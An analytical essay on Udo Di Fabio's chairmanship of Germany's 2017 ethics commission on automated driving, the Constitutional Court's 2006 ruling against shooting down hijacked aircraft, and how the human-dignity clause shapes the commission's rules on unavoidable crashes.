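# Udo Di Fabio and the human-dignity reasoning in Germany's ethics rules for automated driving

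## Di Fabio, the commission and the dignity clause

Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a commission in the summer of 2016 to write ethical guidelines for automated driving, and it published 20 rules in June 2017. The hardest question was whether a manufacturer may program a car to choose whom it will hurt in an unavoidable crash. This was a constitutional question because Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, declares human dignity inviolable, and in 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court had relied on that article to strike down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. At first sight, a car that swerves into one person to spare five looked like the same case on a smaller scale.

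### Udo Di Fabio

The commission's chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Court. Born in Duisburg in 1954, he became a local government official in 1970, went back for his school-leaving certificate, and then studied law and social sciences. He took a doctorate in law in 1987 and another in sociology in 1990, the second under Niklas Luhmann, whose theory treats law, politics and the economy as separate systems, each with its own logic. From December 1999 to December 2011 he sat in the Court's Second Senate, one of its two panels, where he prepared decisions on matters including the Lisbon Treaty, the European arrest warrant and financial aid for Greece. He has also held a chair of public law at Bonn since 2003. The First Senate decided the aircraft case, so Di Fabio had no vote in the judgment that his commission later had to address.

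His earlier academic work is closer to the subject than his work as a judge. The thesis that qualified him for a professorship, *Risikoentscheidungen im Rechtsstaat* ("Risk decisions under the rule of law"), dealt with fields of administrative law such as the regulation of medicines. An authority that licenses a self-driving car, like one that licenses a drug, knows that the product may harm a few people but cannot yet know which ones.

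Di Fabio's published views on digital technology are based more on self-determination than on dignity. His study *Grundrechtsgeltung in digitalen Systemen* (2016), which involved the collecting society VG Media, examines fundamental rights in digital systems and is subtitled "Self-determination and competition online". In a 2018 interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation, he said that regulation should be guided by private autonomy and freedom of contract, which he takes to be expressions of the self-determination guaranteed by the Basic Law. The interview's title, *Paternalistisch sind schon die Internetkonzerne unterwegs*, is his complaint that internet companies already behave paternalistically. He argued that platforms weaken both private autonomy and freedom of contract because users know too little about the bargain they enter, in which the service is free and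 the company makes money from their data.

Di Fabio thinks the state has a duty to make sure that people can in practice enforce their fundamental rights in private contracts. At the very least, it must keep watching whether private autonomy, fair competition and diversity of opinion have enough room. He also worries about politicians becoming paternalistic themselves, since the state's task is to make freedom possible. Applying this to cars, he suggested that authorities might approve a vehicle for automated driving only if drivers can retrieve their data and take it elsewhere. The state would have to ensure that the customer "remains the subject".

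The interview mentions neither unavoidable crashes nor Article 1. Di Fabio said that transport ministers of the G7 and G20 countries took up the commission's results so quickly because Germany has a strong car industry. He expected the same to apply to artificial intelligence. Europe could set rules for it if it had strong AI of its own, but would otherwise end up with defensive rules.

### Fourteen members and ten months

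The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) described its task as developing "the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving". Di Fabio was one of four lawyers among its fourteen members. The others were Eric Hilgendorf, who teaches criminal law at Würzburg, Dirk Heckmann, who teaches public law at Passau, and Kay Nehm, a former federal public prosecutor. Matthias Lutz-Bachmann came from philosophy, Christoph Lütge from business ethics, Armin Grunwald from technology assessment, Manfred Broy from computer science and Henning Kagermann from the national academy of engineering. The remaining members were one executive each from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the motorists' club ADAC, the head of the federation of consumer organisations, and Anton Losinger, an auxiliary bishop of Augsburg. No member specifically represented pedestrians or cyclists,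 the people most likely to be harmed by how a car is programmed to act in a crash.

Christoph Lütge (2017), in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*, dates the appointment to July 2016 and remarks that hardly any country had produced a broad ethics code before regulating. The members first met on 30 September. They held five plenary meetings, took test drives in experimental cars, and in January 2017 heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on dilemma situations. The commission used this term for cases where a vehicle cannot avoid causing one of two harms that nobody can weigh against each other. Five working groups did the detailed work on unavoidable harm, data, the interface between human and machine, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. Di Fabio led none of these groups,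 and Hilgendorf led the one on unavoidable harm.

Some of the specialists doubted from the start that dilemmas deserved so much attention. In statements that appeared with the first meeting, in Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), Grunwald pointed out that ordinary traffic kills about 3,500 people a year in Germany, and that the ethical problem lies there far more than in borderline cases. Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering at Darmstadt and an adviser to the ministry, said that the outcome of each option open to a machine in a dilemma would be very uncertain. Any ethical rule would therefore have to work together with a statistical model, and he wondered whether an ethics council was up to that. Both points are fair, but the legal question remains, because a manufacturer has to program some behaviour even for the rare case.

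Di Fabio's own contribution to the result is hard to establish. He chaired the commission and presented its report with Dobrindt in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), an announcement by acatech, the academy of engineering. Traffic Technology Today reported his summary that the guidelines allow the approval of automated systems but set requirements on safety and human dignity, among other things. In the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung interview, he admitted that he had at first been sceptical about working with so many disciplines, but had changed his mind because information about what was technically possible made it easier to answer the ethical and legal questions.

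The only other signs of Di Fabio's influence are weak. The German text of rule 4, which the federal government later passed to parliament (Bundesregierung 2017), contains the unusual word *Entfaltungsordnung*, roughly an order in which people can develop freely. Di Fabio used the same word in the interview a year later, but he may have picked it up from the commission. In the passage on victims, a footnote cites a 1993 text by Luhmann, Di Fabio's old supervisor, on whether modern society still has any norms that it cannot give up, but Hilgendorf could just as well have added that citation. The other footnotes to that passage cite Hilgendorf, Nida-Rümelin, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and several other scholars, but no work by Di Fabio.

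The appeal to dignity did not depend on the chairman either. Losinger was already making it in an interview in early November 2016, five weeks after the first meeting. Asked what weight Christian values would have in the commission, he said there was no need to speak of specifically Christian ones, because dignity and the right to life are basic values of the constitution. He then discussed a car that must hit either a young mother with a pram or an old woman on crutches. He thought nobody could really solve such cases, but he cited Article 1 as making it clear that no one may prefer one person to another for their personal features or weigh them against each other.

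The interviewers also raised a television drama in which a fighter pilot shoots down a hijacked plane with 164 passengers to save 70,000 people in a stadium. About 86 per cent of viewers had voted to acquit him. Losinger said he would not have acquitted the pilot under any circumstances, and that the number of lives is no criterion for who may live. The published rules are less categorical about numbers than he was, but the members were still categorical about personal features. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM, Lütge rejected any choice between a child and an older person on the ground that human dignity is inviolable.

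The rules were non-binding recommendations. The federal government responded with an action plan, which it sent to parliament on 24 August 2017. It promised to keep the road traffic law under review, to have a catalogue of test scenarios drawn up for a neutral body, and to force no one to use an automated vehicle. It also promised a legal framework that would make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents binding. It named three: prevent such situations as far as possible, always put avoiding injury to people before avoiding damage to property, and never grade people by personal characteristics. The list omits the ban on offsetting victims, which means treating one person's death as justified because it saves others, although the government had reported that ban among the commission's findings earlier in the plan. The government also announced further study of dilemma scenarios.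 *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a later legal article, says the commission's report paved the way for Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving.

### Dignity, life and blame in German law

The dignity clause matters most for offsetting because of how German courts apply it. Article 1(1) states that human dignity is inviolable and that all state authority must respect and protect it. Parliament cannot change this principle even by amending the constitution. With most fundamental rights, a court first asks whether the state has interfered with the right, and then weighs whether the aim is important enough to justify the interference. If the court finds an interference with dignity, it does no weighing and the measure is unconstitutional, however many people it would have saved. The commission placed the Court's 2006 reasoning among the few absolute prohibitions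 that a constitutional state allows itself, beside the ban on torturing people in custody, and noted that weighing is otherwise a normal part of any legal order with a moral basis.

Article 2(2) protects life and bodily integrity but lets a statute limit both, even though an interference with someone's life usually ends it. Police laws in many of the federal states, for example, allow an officer to shoot a hostage-taker dead if nothing else will save the hostage. The state also licenses road traffic knowing that thousands will die in it, and registering a car is not considered an attack on human dignity.

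If a crash program affects only the right to life, parliament may permit it for good reasons, which can include the number of people it saves, but that number is irrelevant if the program violates dignity.

The usual test for a violation of dignity is the object formula, which the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig worked out in the 1950s and the Court adopted. Under this formula, the state violates dignity when it treats a person as a mere object and denies their standing as a subject. The idea goes back to Kant's principle that one must treat humanity, in oneself and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip and has their own purpose in making it. In a 1970 decision on wiretapping, the Court conceded that the formula can only indicate a direction.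 People are constantly the objects of laws and circumstances that they have to put up with, so treatment violates their dignity only if it also calls their standing as a subject into question. It is unclear how the formula applies to someone who dies because of a rule that others made before anyone could know whom it would kill.

The commission also used Kant to make another argument. If a person's moral self-determination is the basis of a rational life, the members argued, then software that settles in advance whether a driver lives or dies takes that decision away from the driver, even when it decides correctly. This concern is about being governed by others rather than being used by them, and it is much closer to what Di Fabio has written about under his own name.

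The state's duty to respect dignity forbids it to violate anyone's dignity itself, while its duty to protect dignity requires it to step in when others threaten it. The Court has recognised a duty to protect life as well, most famously in its 1975 judgment on abortion. But the state can normally choose how to protect people. In October 1977, the family of Hanns Martin Schleyer, the employers' president held by terrorists, asked the Court to order the government to exchange prisoners for him. The Court refused because the government was entitled to decide how to protect his life, and the kidnappers killed him within days. The state has no such choice about obethe prohibition on violating dignity, so its duty to protect some people cannot easily justify violating the dignity of others. Carmakers are not the state, so these duties affect their software only indirectly, through the parliament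 that makes traffic law and the authority that approves the vehicle.

German criminal law separates the question of whether an act is unlawful from whether the person who did it is to blame, so an act may be unlawful but excused. Someone who breaks a window to get a child out of a burning house does nothing unlawful, because the child's life clearly outweighs the glass. Under the prevailing view, this reasoning never justifies killing a bystander, because one life does not outweigh another and five do not outweigh one. The Criminal Code does excuse a person who kills to escape a mortal danger to themselves or someone close to them, if there was no other way out. It has no such provision for saving strangers.

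The standard example of saving strangers comes from the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, who in 1951 imagined a railwayman diverting a runaway goods wagon from a full passenger train onto a track where men are working. Most German scholars would call this unlawful, though many would still excuse him. Because an excused act remains unlawful, the workers would be entitled to stop him by force. The commission accepted that a human driver who kills one person to save others may likewise act unlawfully without being culpable. But judges grant this excuse afterwards because of the predicament the person was in at that moment, whereas the programmer of a crash algorithm has months to think the decision over.

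## What the Court decided about hijacked aircraft in 2006

The Court struck down § 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act of January 2005, which let the armed forces attack an aircraft if they had to assume that someone meant to use it to kill people and if nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence minister, or a cabinet colleague standing in for the minister, could give the order. Air force pilots first had to observe the plane and try to warn and redirect it. If that failed, they could force it off course, force it to land or fire warning shots. An attack under § 14(3) was allowed only after these steps.

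The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* describes two events behind the Act. On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States. On 5 January 2003, an armed man seized a light aircraft and circled above Frankfurt's banking district. He threatened to fly into the European Central Bank unless he was allowed a telephone call to the United States. The police evacuated the city centre and two fighter jets took off. After about half an hour it became clear that the man was confused and acting alone, and he landed once he had got what he wanted. According to the case note *Aerial Security Law*, the government cited both events when it proposed the Act a year later. The Frankfurt incident was an odd argument for a power to shoot down aircraft, because it ended safely as a result of nobody shooting.

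Four lawyers, a patent attorney and an airline captain challenged the law. They had never been on a hijacked plane, but they flew often, and the Court thought it unreasonable to make them wait until they became victims.

### Two separate grounds

The Court's first ground for striking down the law was that the federation had no power to pass it. This ground applied regardless of who was on board the aircraft. In Germany, the federal states are responsible for policing. Article 35 of the Basic Law lets the armed forces help the state police in natural disasters and grave accidents, but the First Senate interpreted this as allowing them to use only the kinds of equipment that police have, not military weapons. When an emergency affects more than one state, Article 35 also requires the whole federal government to decide on the deployment. Under the Act, a single minister would usually have decided,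 because there would have been no time to assemble the cabinet.

The Court also held that the law violated the right to life in conjunction with human dignity, but only insofar as it allowed the killing of innocent people on the plane.

### From helpless passengers to a violation of dignity

The Court held that any statute limiting the right to life must also respect dignity, because human life is the "vital basis" of dignity. It then applied the object formula to the passengers and crew. They are trapped in a confined space and cannot influence what happens to them, which already makes them objects of the hijackers. They are just as helpless against the state if it decides to shoot, so the state also treats them as mere objects. It kills them "as a means to save others" and decides alone whether they will live, which denies them the value that every human being has.

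The phrase about means is not quite exact, because the passengers' deaths do not save anyone. The people on the ground would be just as safe if the air force shot down an empty plane. A state that killed someone for their organs would be using that person much more literally. The Court is more convincing when it points out that the state is disposing of people who did nothing to cause the danger, cannot escape it, and are themselves entitled to the state's protection.

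The judges also considered what a minister could know. Vereinigung Cockpit, a pilots' association, told them that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious plane, so the hijackers' aims would generally remain speculation until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that messages from the cabin to the cockpit, and from there to the ground, are prone to error, and that the situation on board can change within seconds. The people on board might also do something that made shooting unnecessary. The Court noted that passengers may have intervened on the fourth plane hijacked on 11 September, which crashed near Pittsburgh.

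The judgment leaves unclear how much it depends on these facts. The Court found it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in such a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" suggests that the killing would be forbidden even if the minister knew everything. *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, by the constitutional lawyer Oliver Lepsius, gives uncertainty more weight. Lepsius allowed fifteen minutes for the alarm and another fifteen for the jets to reach the plane, over a country that an airliner can cross in an hour. He considered the Act largely symbolic and unable to achieve its purpose, though he conceded that the Court did not explicitly say so. In fact, the Court held that the power could work in some cases where only attackers were on board. If the ruling rested on uncertainty, better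 information would weaken it, but the text of the judgment gives little support for that reading.

### Five defences of the law

The Court rejected five arguments for the law. The first was that people who board a plane know that hijackings happen and presumably consent to being shot down if necessary. Ekkehart Reimer's 2006 case note, *Die Schwäche des Rechtsstaats ist seine Stärke* ("The weakness of the constitutional state is its strength"), cites a 2002 article by Hochhuth for this idea. The judges called the argument an "entirely preposterous fiction". That is a good answer to a claim about what passengers actually want, but it does not address the more careful claim that everyone would have reason to favour such a rule in advance, without knowing whether they would be on the plane or on the ground.

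The Court held that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live, so it rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway and would lose only minutes. It made the supplementary point that usually nobody could be sure the passengers were doomed.

A third argument was that the people on board were part of the weapon. Reimer attributes it to Epping, who raised it in the Bundestag's interior committee. The Court rejected this argument most harshly, saying that anyone who argues this way no longer sees the victims as human beings and counts them as parts of a thing.

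The Court was much more cautious about the idea that individuals may have to sacrifice their lives for the community. It did not decide whether the Basic Law contains such a duty. If it does, the duty could apply only to attacks aimed at destroying the state and its legal order. The Act dealt with other grave incidents, which might be the work of terrorists, ordinary criminals or mentally unstable people. Even a politically motivated attack of this kind would not threaten the existence of the state.

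The last argument for shooting down the plane was the state's duty to protect the people on the ground. The Court replied that the state may fulfil this duty only by constitutional means. The people on the plane also have a right to protection, and the state would not only be withholding it but killing them itself.

Before the judgment, some lawyers tried to strengthen this defence with the Schleyer case, in which the Court let the government decide how to protect a hostage. Robbers told the interior committee that when protecting one life means endangering another, the government may choose between them. Reimer argues that the precedent does not fit because the Schleyer judgment was meant to keep the government free to decide under blackmail, and hijackers who want to crash a plane are not demanding a decision. He adds that Schleyer was killed by his kidnappers, and the state at most failed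 to prevent it.

### The limits of the judgment

The Court held that human dignity does not prevent the state from shooting down an aircraft that is unmanned or carries only attackers. Attackers have dignity too, but the state respects them as responsible subjects when it makes them bear the consequences of their choices, and they can save themselves at any time by calling off the attack. Because dignity did not rule out force in these cases, the Court applied the ordinary proportionality test, weighing the attackers' lives against those of the people on the ground, and found shooting down the aircraft proportionate. The provision was still void, even for these cases, because the federation had no power to enact it.

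The Court treated people who might be hit by falling debris differently from the passengers, although both groups are equally innocent. It said that the minister must take the danger to people on the ground into account, and that the air force should not shoot if debris is certain to injure or kill people in a densely populated area. But this danger did not make the law invalid. So a statute may permit an operation that puts uninvolved people at some risk, but not the deliberate killing of people whose deaths are practically certain. Reimer similarly thinks that, in an extreme case, the state may endanger bystanders if this is unavoidable in saving a victim's life, but may not deliberately kill bystanders to reduce a mere risk to others.

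The judges decided only that parliament may not make the killing lawful by authorising it in advance. They left open how criminal law would treat a minister who gave the order anyway or a pilot who carried it out. A criminal court could therefore still find the act unlawful but excused, so the television viewers who acquitted the fictional fighter pilot were not necessarily contradicting the judgment.

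The Court decided that the state may not pass a law allowing it to deliberately kill innocent people trapped in a danger that others created, even to save more people. The ruling also concerns operations by the armed forces outside a state of war, and it contains no general theory of how to choose between lives. The judges did not have to decide whether the same reasoning applies where the state itself kills nobody, or where nobody yet knows who the victims will be.

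### Critics and replies

Much of the criticism came from lawyers who liked the result. Lepsius approved of most of the judgment but objected that the Court had decided more than it needed to. The lack of federal power was enough to strike down the law, and he thought the judges had gone on to dignity partly because the public expected it. Reimer, too, called the dignity passage an obiter dictum, a remark not strictly needed for the outcome. Lepsius himself gives the best reply, which is that if the Court had stopped at the first ground, parliament could have amended the constitution and passed the law again. The Court's formal order also lists the dignity clause among the provisions the law violated.

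Lepsius was more worried about how blunt the dignity clause is. He wanted the Court to keep it as a last resort because every use removes a subject from parliament's control, and he pointed out that the judges had been invoking it rather often. They were more restrained in this case than his complaint suggests, since the absolute ban covers only innocent people on board and ordinary weighing applies to everyone else. Reimer makes the same point in their defence. He thinks a guarantee without exceptions is tolerable only if courts define its scope narrowly, and that the Court did so here.

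Lepsius also thought that the judgment had separated dignity from life. On his reading, the violation lay in treating people as objects without legal protection, and the argument did not depend on their deaths. He welcomed this, because the 1975 abortion judgment had tied the two rights so closely that any law touching on life risked an absolute ban. But the 2006 judgment still describes dignity and life as closely linked and cites the two articles together. Lepsius admitted that the Court had either lacked the courage to announce the change or not noticed it. His reading is attractive, but it is more a proposal for how the law should develop than a description of the judgment.

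The Court gave the duty to protect only a short passage, which surprised Lepsius, because he could not imagine a case better suited to it. Otto Schily, then interior minister, had relied on the duty to defend the law, and scholars such as Josef Isensee, whose 1983 book argued for a fundamental right to security, had helped to make it popular. Lepsius welcomed its smaller role. Reimer gives two reasons why the duty should yield to the right not to be killed, even though both protect life. The text of the Basic Law is more categorical about what the state must not do than about what it must do, and a prohibition on killing can be applied directly, while a duty to protect leaves open what the state should do. He limits this priority to conflicts within the same right. On this basis, he argues that the right to life would have been enough to protect the passengers, without any appeal to dignity,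 at least where equal numbers of people were in danger and the facts were certain.

The legal philosopher Michael Pawlik raised the most fundamental objection. Writing in 2004, before the judgment, he distinguished normal situations, in which the law can function, from borderline ones, in which the state is under threat. Under his version of the social contract, individuals must in principle accept giving up their lives if the state cannot otherwise preserve its existence and constitutional identity. He attached conditions, including compensation for the victims' families, and the Act did not meet them. Reimer answers that the Basic Law contains no such rule. The closest provision gives citizens, not the state, the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order. If the state appealed to some higher law instead, it would reverse the usual role of natural law, which individuals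 have invoked against their rulers. Reimer concedes that a philosopher may still choose the utilitarian answer after careful thought, but he denies that anyone can prove it from premises that constitutional lawyers would have to share.

Reimer supports the ban but warns that terrorists may prefer to attack Germany if they know its air force will not shoot. He thinks this gives the state more reason to take precautions on the ground, for example by checking passengers and luggage more strictly, securing cockpit doors or fitting planes with remote controls.

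### The Second Senate's three questions

Di Fabio sat in the Second Senate, which took no part in the 2006 judgment but had a related case in which Bavaria and Hesse had asked it to review §§ 13 to 15 of the Act. After the judgment, the two states declared the part of their application about § 14(3) settled. That left the rules on when and how the armed forces could be deployed and could warn a plane or force it to land.

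According to the plenary decision of the Federal Constitutional Court (2012), the Second Senate asked the First in May 2010 whether it still held that federal power to pass these rules could come only from Article 35, that Article 35 forbids the use of specifically military weapons, and that the defence minister may not decide alone in an emergency affecting several states. None of these questions concerned dignity. The First Senate confirmed all three views in October, and in May 2011 the Second Senate referred the dispute to the plenary, in which both Senates sit together. Di Fabio was a member of the Second Senate throughout this period but had left the Court by the time the plenary decided on 3 July 2012.

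The plenary rejected the first two views and upheld the third. It found that the federation can rely on its power over air transport, and that the armed forces may use military weapons in a disaster under narrow conditions. But only the whole government may decide to deploy the forces, even in an emergency. The Second Senate applied these answers in March 2013, striking down the minister's emergency power and upholding the other deployment rules (Federal Constitutional Court, *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013).

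This makes the dignity ground more important than it was in 2006. Parliament could now write a law that gives the decision to the whole cabinet and meets the narrow conditions for using military weapons. Such a law might well overcome the first objection, and then only the dignity ground would prevent it from covering planes with innocent passengers.

When the government did seek wider powers to shoot, it avoided this problem by limiting them to unmanned aircraft. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), a bill responding to drone sightings over critical infrastructure, lets the armed forces use weapons against such aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. The Bundestag passed it unchanged on 26 February 2026, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, let it through in March, as Stemmler (2026) reported in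 *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*.

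## How the commission applied the judgment to cars

The commission accepted the 2006 judgment as a limit on crash programming, but argued that a program can stay within that limit if its makers write it before anyone knows who the victims will be. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the transport ministry's English edition of the report, lists the 20 rules in four pages and gives the members' reasons in a longer discussion. The German original, BMVI's *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), is the better guide to the legal argument, because the translation doesn't clearly separate several terms that German lawyers distinguish.

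The commission's members appealed to dignity when they forbade killing some people to save others, defended programs that lower everyone's risk, and objected to anyone deciding in advance whether another person will live. Each use makes sense by itself, but all three are hard to apply together in the same car.

The discussion concerns cars that can drive without human help, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. The members admitted that no car could yet predict the results of a crash reliably enough to compare them. They assumed that cars could do this anyway, because artificial intelligence was developing fast. At that pace, they thought their judgments were more likely to prove too limited than too far-reaching.

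### People before property

Rule 2 puts the protection of people above all other considerations of utility. It also allows the state to license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Rule 7 applies the same ranking to an unavoidable crash. As far as the technology allows, manufacturers must program a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.

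The members had trouble even with this simple ranking. A car might avoid a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker and cause an oil spill, or it might do damage that cuts off a big city's electricity. To minimise injuries consistently, the car would have to predict who would later suffer from such damage. The members kept the rule because manufacturers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

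According to the English text, damaging property is "always" preferred. The German word is *grundsätzlich*, which lawyers commonly use for a principle that allows exceptions. The tanker example suggests that the members meant to allow exceptions.

### The ban on offsetting victims

For choices between people, the commission started from the 2006 judgment's ban on sacrificing innocent people to save others. The members did not mention that the Court had ruled only on killing by the state. They conceded that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute the position, but wrote that lawmakers should follow it.

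Rule 9 prohibits a car in an unavoidable accident from choosing between people based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Those who take part in creating traffic risks may not sacrifice an uninvolved person.

The judgment most directly supports the ban on offsetting victims against one another. It supports the ban on distinguishing between people by personal features less directly, since nobody had proposed choosing which planes to shoot down according to who was on board. But the Court held that people with only minutes to live were owed no less protection than anyone else, and the same reasoning would rule out programming a car to spare a child over an older person because the child has more years ahead.

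The English version of rule 9 prohibits "any distinction" based on personal features, but the German version prohibits any *Qualifizierung*, which is closer to grading people. The difference matters because, under rule 5, manufacturers are to design cars that drive defensively and protect vulnerable road users. A car may therefore slow down near a child on the kerb, since children run into the road, but it may not steer towards an adult because the other person in its path is a child.

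The commission classified every killing or serious injury of a person by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. The German term, *Unrecht*, does not imply that anyone is to blame. The members called the individual "sacrosanct" and said that nobody may impose a duty on people to sacrifice themselves for others, even if that is the only way to save those others.

This raised the worry that carmakers might have to answer for every death. The commission replied with a comparison to airbags. If an airbag goes off when it should not and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to minimise such risks. The members thought the same principle applied to collision avoidance systems.

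They cited no case law for this, but a suitable precedent existed. In *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, a BMW driver claimed that two side airbags had gone off when he drove through a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge. He said they had injured his carotid artery and that he later had a stroke. Two lower courts dismissed his claim, but the Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back. It held that manufacturers must eliminate the risk of misfiring as far as is technically possible and economically reasonable, and that common industry practice may fall short of this standard. If a danger remains, whether the manufacturer may sell the product at all depends on the size and likelihood of the harm and on the product's benefits.

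Carmakers therefore still have demanding duties under the airbag comparison. They must also warn users about remaining dangers so that users can decide whether to accept them, but a pedestrian whom the car hits never had that choice. The comparison also fits faulty sensors better than deliberate crash programs, because an airbag that misfires has malfunctioned, whereas a car that steers into one person to save five is doing what its makers intended.

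### Lowering everyone's risk

Rule 9 also allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Without this permission, the bans would leave it doubtful whether a manufacturer could take the number of victims into account at all. The members defended the permission by distinguishing crash programming from both the aircraft case and Welzel's runaway wagon, because a programmer works with probabilities, when nobody yet knows who will be injured or killed.

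Lütge gave the same explanation in his interview with TUM. He said the hijacked plane contains real people we can identify, while a general program reduces casualties without classifying the victims beforehand or knowing who they are. He added that the commission had debated the point at length.

The members had in mind a program that would cause property damage rather than injury, and injury rather than death, and would injure or kill as few people as possible. These aims can conflict, for example if a car must either graze several people or kill one. Lütge thought the car should graze the several people, because the severity of the harm matters as well as the number of people harmed.

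The commission reasoned that a program that minimises victims could be compatible with Article 1(1) if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. The members argued that, before anyone could identify the victims, such a program benefited even the people it would later sacrifice, because it lowered their chance of dying too.

The commission's members drew a comparison with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few recipients, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. The members still considered vaccination to be in everyone's interest because it reduces the overall risk of infection.

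To see what the condition does, suppose a town has 500,000 people who travel only by car and 500,000 who only walk, and each has a 40-in-a-million chance of dying in traffic in a given year. The expected number of deaths that year is 40. The town can choose between two crash programs.

| | Yearly risk for each car occupant | Yearly risk for each pedestrian | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 in a million | 40 in a million | 40 |
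| Programme A | 30 in a million | 30 in a million | 30 |
| Programme B | 10 in a million | 44 in a million | 27 |

Programme B kills the fewest people, but it fails the condition because it makes walking more dangerous than it is today. It could do this without being designed to harm pedestrians, for example by swerving onto the pavement whenever a head-on collision would kill two occupants and the swerve would kill only one pedestrian. Each swerve saves a life overall, but the people killed are always pedestrians. Programme B would satisfy rule 2's requirement of a positive balance of risks, since 27 deaths are fewer than 40, but pedestrians could still object that it was never in their interest.

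The commission cites an article on this problem, *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (Hevelke 2016), which it lists as joint work with Nida-Rümelin. The article discusses a program that weighs potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries. Its central concerns include that such a program could put certain groups at higher risk, use victims as instruments and create bad incentives.

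The condition is stricter than the reason the members gave for it. A third program could lower the occupants' risk to 20 in a million and the pedestrians' risk to 36, for a total of 28 deaths. Everyone would be safer than today and so would have some reason to welcome it, but the reduction would be far from equal. Read literally, the condition excludes this program and allows program A, under which two more people die. The commission also described the program as minimising risks for everyone "in the same manner", but that phrase does not settle whether equal treatment requires equal benefits. Vaccination would hardly pass the literal test either, because a disease threatens some people much more than others.

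The members said only that such a program *could* be justified, at least without violating Article 1(1). They did not examine whether it would also respect the right to life under Article 2(2). Rule 9 calls the general program *vertretbar*, or defensible, which is how German lawyers describe a view that one can reasonably hold even if others disagree. The English "justifiable" sounds stronger. In German criminal law a justified act is lawful, and the commission had just insisted that killing by a vehicle is never lawful.

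The members also denied that their argument allowed a car to sacrifice one person to save several, yet they called the eventual victims of a permissible program "those sacrificed". The best way to reconcile the two passages is to apply them at different times. Before a crash, a manufacturer may adopt a general program that makes everyone safer. Once the crash happens, the victims' deaths are still wrongs, and the lives saved do not cancel them out. It remains unclear what a programmer should do if the program works by making the choices that the ban forbids.

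In its response to the report, the German government gave the bans priority over the permission. It said a program that reduces the number of injuries might be defensible, but only if it does not rank people, offset victims against one another or sacrifice uninvolved people. This is a plausible reading of rule 9, which lists the bans and the permission side by side. But the government's summary left out the condition that the program reduce every road user's risk equally, which appears only in the commission's discussion, not in the 20 rules.

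### Decisions made by someone else

The commission used an example to illustrate its Kantian worry about software that decides for the driver. A car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff and die, or stay on the road and risk killing the children. In a fully automated car, the programmer or a self-learning system would have to make that choice.

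The members did not say which choice was correct. Either would be somebody else's decision (*Fremdentscheidung*), and the programmer would have to make it in general terms, without an intuitive grasp of the particular situation. If the state prescribed the program, it would be telling people in a very paternalistic way how to act when their own lives were at stake. The members viewed such a development critically but did not call for a ban.

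This argument is mainly about drivers. The children have no say in either version, and a passenger in a driverless taxi would not have been steering. The argument is therefore weakest for the fully driverless cars that the commission was supposed to consider.

Rule 8 states more generally that decisions in genuine dilemmas depend on the specific situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, so nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. The English text's example, a decision "between one human life and another", sounds like a choice between two individuals, but the German *Leben gegen Leben* (life against life) could equally cover one person against five.

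Rule 8's wording is compatible with the permission to reduce casualties, because a program can be defensible without being beyond doubt. But rule 8 gives a manufacturer little help in choosing a program. The commission suggested that an independent public body, such as a federal office for investigating accidents involving automated vehicles, should systematically collect and evaluate experience.

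The members were firmer about the people inside the car. They considered it incompatible with human dignity to require drivers or users to sacrifice their lives for others. In the English edition, self-protection is therefore not automatically subordinate to the protection of "innocent parties", although those involved in mobility risks must not sacrifice "those who are not involved". Both phrases refer to the same people, called *Unbeteiligte* in BMVI's German text, so the commission was saying that occupants need not always give way to uninvolved people but in principle may not sacrifice them either.

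On the cliff road, these principles seem to exclude both choices. Driving over the edge would sacrifice the occupant, and driving into the children would sacrifice people who arguably did nothing to create the dangers of motor traffic. The commission did not define who counts as uninvolved. Lütge discussed a similar case with one child, a rock face on one side and a drop on the other, and said that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver. In his view, the car could only brake as effectively as possible. Braking is sensible, but he had assumed that the car could not stop in time, so the child might still die.

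The protection of occupants is also hard to reconcile with the argument from unknown victims. A programme that sometimes steered the car over the cliff might lower everyone's risk, particularly if most people are occupants on some days and pedestrians on others, and nobody knows when it is written which occupant will die. The members nevertheless rejected a duty of self-sacrifice, pointing out that the person's role as driver or user is fixed in advance. So even when the victims are unknown, whether a programme is acceptable can depend on whether it singles out people in a particular role, as programme B does with pedestrians.

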